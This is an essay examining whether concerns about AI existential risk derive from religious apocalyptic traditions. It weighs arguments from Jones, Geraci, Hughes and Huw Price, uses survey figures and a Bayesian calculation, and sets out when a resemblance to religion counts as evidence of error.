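Even a close resemblance doesn't show that one set of ideas came from another. Jones, a political theorist, points out that a neighbour's drive will be wet if it has rained, but a sprinkler may also have wet it. Scholars who look for apocalyptic influence often overlook other explanations. When President George W. Bush announced air strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he said that the terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars heard an allusion to a passage in Revelation in which the powerful hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones thinks that Bush mentioned caves because the Taliban were hiding in them.

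Jones therefore proposes that scholars claim influence only where a secular author explicitly refers to religious apocalyptic ideas and finds something attractive in them. Friedrich Engels, an atheist, meets this test because he praised the radical preacher Thomas Müntzer and read Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal. Kurzweil arguably meets it too, and some writers on superintelligence have openly drawn on Teilhard. Bostrom's 2002 paper does not meet the test, since it sets religious doomsday scenarios aside. Jones admits that the test will miss authors who absorbed religious ideas without noticing. In such cases, he holds, scholars can point out a similarity but should not claim to know its cause.

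Geraci also draws evidence from a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed ceremonies when some Japanese factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci argues that Japanese people welcomed robots as partners, while Western authors, with an apocalyptic tradition behind them, imagined escaping into machines. If religious background shapes what people expect from robots, it is more plausible that the field inherited ideas from religion.

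Two countries are a small sample, however, and Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, those who had studied in Asia gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same odds for about 74 years. If a Christian background made people expect such a change soon, the North American group should have given the shorter estimate.

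Apocalyptic hopes also appear outside Christianity and related religions. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) treats millennialism as something found across cultures. Buddhist sects in imperial China, for example, expected the future Buddha Maitreya to come and remake the world. If people in many traditions invent such stories, modern writers may have invented another one for the same psychological reasons. That would weaken the claim that they inherited it, but a critic could then argue that the stories are suspect because they come from a human weakness.

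### Whether the origin matters

Neither the origin of a belief nor its resemblance to scripture settles whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation from every direction in the sky, which fitted a hot early universe and was very hard to explain with Hoyle's alternative theory.

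People can also use this method against the critics who rely on it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, invents a much longer acronym and traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism. It cites no sources, and a commenter asked whether it was satire. The discussion below it has a better example, Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's theorem on probability after Bayes's death. Price valued the theorem partly because he thought it helped to prove the existence of God, but atheists have since used it without difficulty.

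A belief's origins matter when nothing else supports it. Someone who expects the world to end only because their parents did should be less confident after learning that their parents had no evidence. Critics therefore need to show either that the arguments for existential risk fail on their merits or that nobody would find them persuasive without a religious upbringing.

The best attempt to answer this question is an undergraduate essay, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, which compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It argues that apocalyptic predictions have such a poor record that anyone making a new one must show why it is different. Climate scientists can do so. Of 17 models published between 1970 and 2000, all predicted warming, and ten matched the observed rate. AI researchers, the essay argues, have repeatedly promised too much. In 1973 a British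 government report found that the field had disappointed its own workers, and in 1992 Japan ended an $850 million AI programme with little to show for it.

These are good questions, but the comparison with religion adds nothing to them. If AI researchers forecast badly, that is a reason for doubt even if their forecasts look nothing like Revelation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, so their recent error has been to expect too little. Geraci's assessment is out of date for the same reason. He wrote in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018) that the religious parallels cast doubt on Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions, though he granted that technical progress is at least measurable. His example of current AI was a program that suggests short replies to emails. Software has since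 gone far beyond that, though nobody has copied a mind into a machine.

The long list of failed prophecies, which Thelot puts at more than 200 dates, is good evidence against calculating dates from scripture, but it provides little evidence about people who reason from the behaviour of soot or software. As the essay acknowledges, nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record has failed, however great the danger was.

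### Hughes on bias and Price on dismissal

In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, Hughes uses the resemblance to improve estimates of risk. He argues that modern hopes and fears about technology repeat the patterns and errors of older millennial movements. Enthusiasts underestimate dangers, pessimists overestimate them, and fatalists think that nothing they do will matter. Hughes wants researchers to learn these patterns so that they can separate grounded estimates from psychological biases.

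This advice is sensible but leaves open which way to correct. A researcher who notices an apocalyptic tendency in their thinking should perhaps lower their estimate of the danger, but one who looks forward to the singularity should raise it.

Huw Price answers people who use the comparison with religion to end the discussion. In 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that claims about extinction from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Price mentions this remark but mostly replies to an editorial in *Nature*, which had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and questioned the motives of those who did. Price holds that the worse a harm would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He argues that the burden of proof is therefore unequal, because people who want to dismiss the warning must show that it is extremely unlikely to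 be right. Attacking the people who give the warning cannot show this unless the attack bears on their credibility.

Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to wait. The engineers' managers dropped the recommendation, the shuttle launched, and all seven astronauts died. Price admits that the comparison is imperfect, since those engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet designed a machine that matches people at everything.

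His point about the burden of proof can be put in numbers. By Bayes's theorem,

new odds = old odds × (share of true warnings with an apocalyptic shape ÷ share of false warnings with one).

The AI researchers' median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If false warnings are twice as likely as true ones to have an apocalyptic shape, the odds fall to 1 to 38, or about 2.6%. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk. To bring 5% down to that level, the apocalyptic shape would have to be about 500,000 times as common among false warnings as among true ones. A critic can reply that religious habits of thought have already inflated the 5%. That may be so, but the critic would then have to examine how the researchers reached their estimates.

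Price's principle, however, cannot distinguish the field from a religion. A preacher who threatens eternal damnation can use it too, since no loss could be greater. Price's reliance on experts only partly helps, because the leading AI scientists who give the warning are experts in building AI, and nobody has much experience predicting extinction.

### When resemblance would be evidence of error

A feature shared with religion counts against a claim only if false claims are more likely than true ones to have it. Any true warning of human extinction would describe an enormous disaster and urge people to act before it came, so scale and urgency are no reason to doubt a warning. Certainty is a better reason for doubt, because nobody has evidence that could justify certainty about an unprecedented event years away. An author who is certain must be relying on something else. This applies equally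 to Kurzweil's claim that the singularity is inevitable and to anyone who is sure that superintelligent machines will kill us all.

How people respond to a failed prediction is also informative. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven, a claim nobody could check. A forecaster who misses a date, explains what went wrong and changes the method behaves quite differently, even if the new forecast is just as alarming. Critics could test how AI forecasters respond to failure by comparing their old predictions with what they wrote after the dates had passed.

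A resemblance to religion is most damaging when the religious version of a story explains a detail that the evidence does not. One example is the belief that a safe superintelligence would settle every human disagreement. This belief can also do harm, because people who expect a perfect and permanent outcome may accept almost any risk or restriction to reach it. But a researcher can give it up and still have good reason to worry that a machine might escape control, since Wiener's argument about badly stated purposes does not depend on it.
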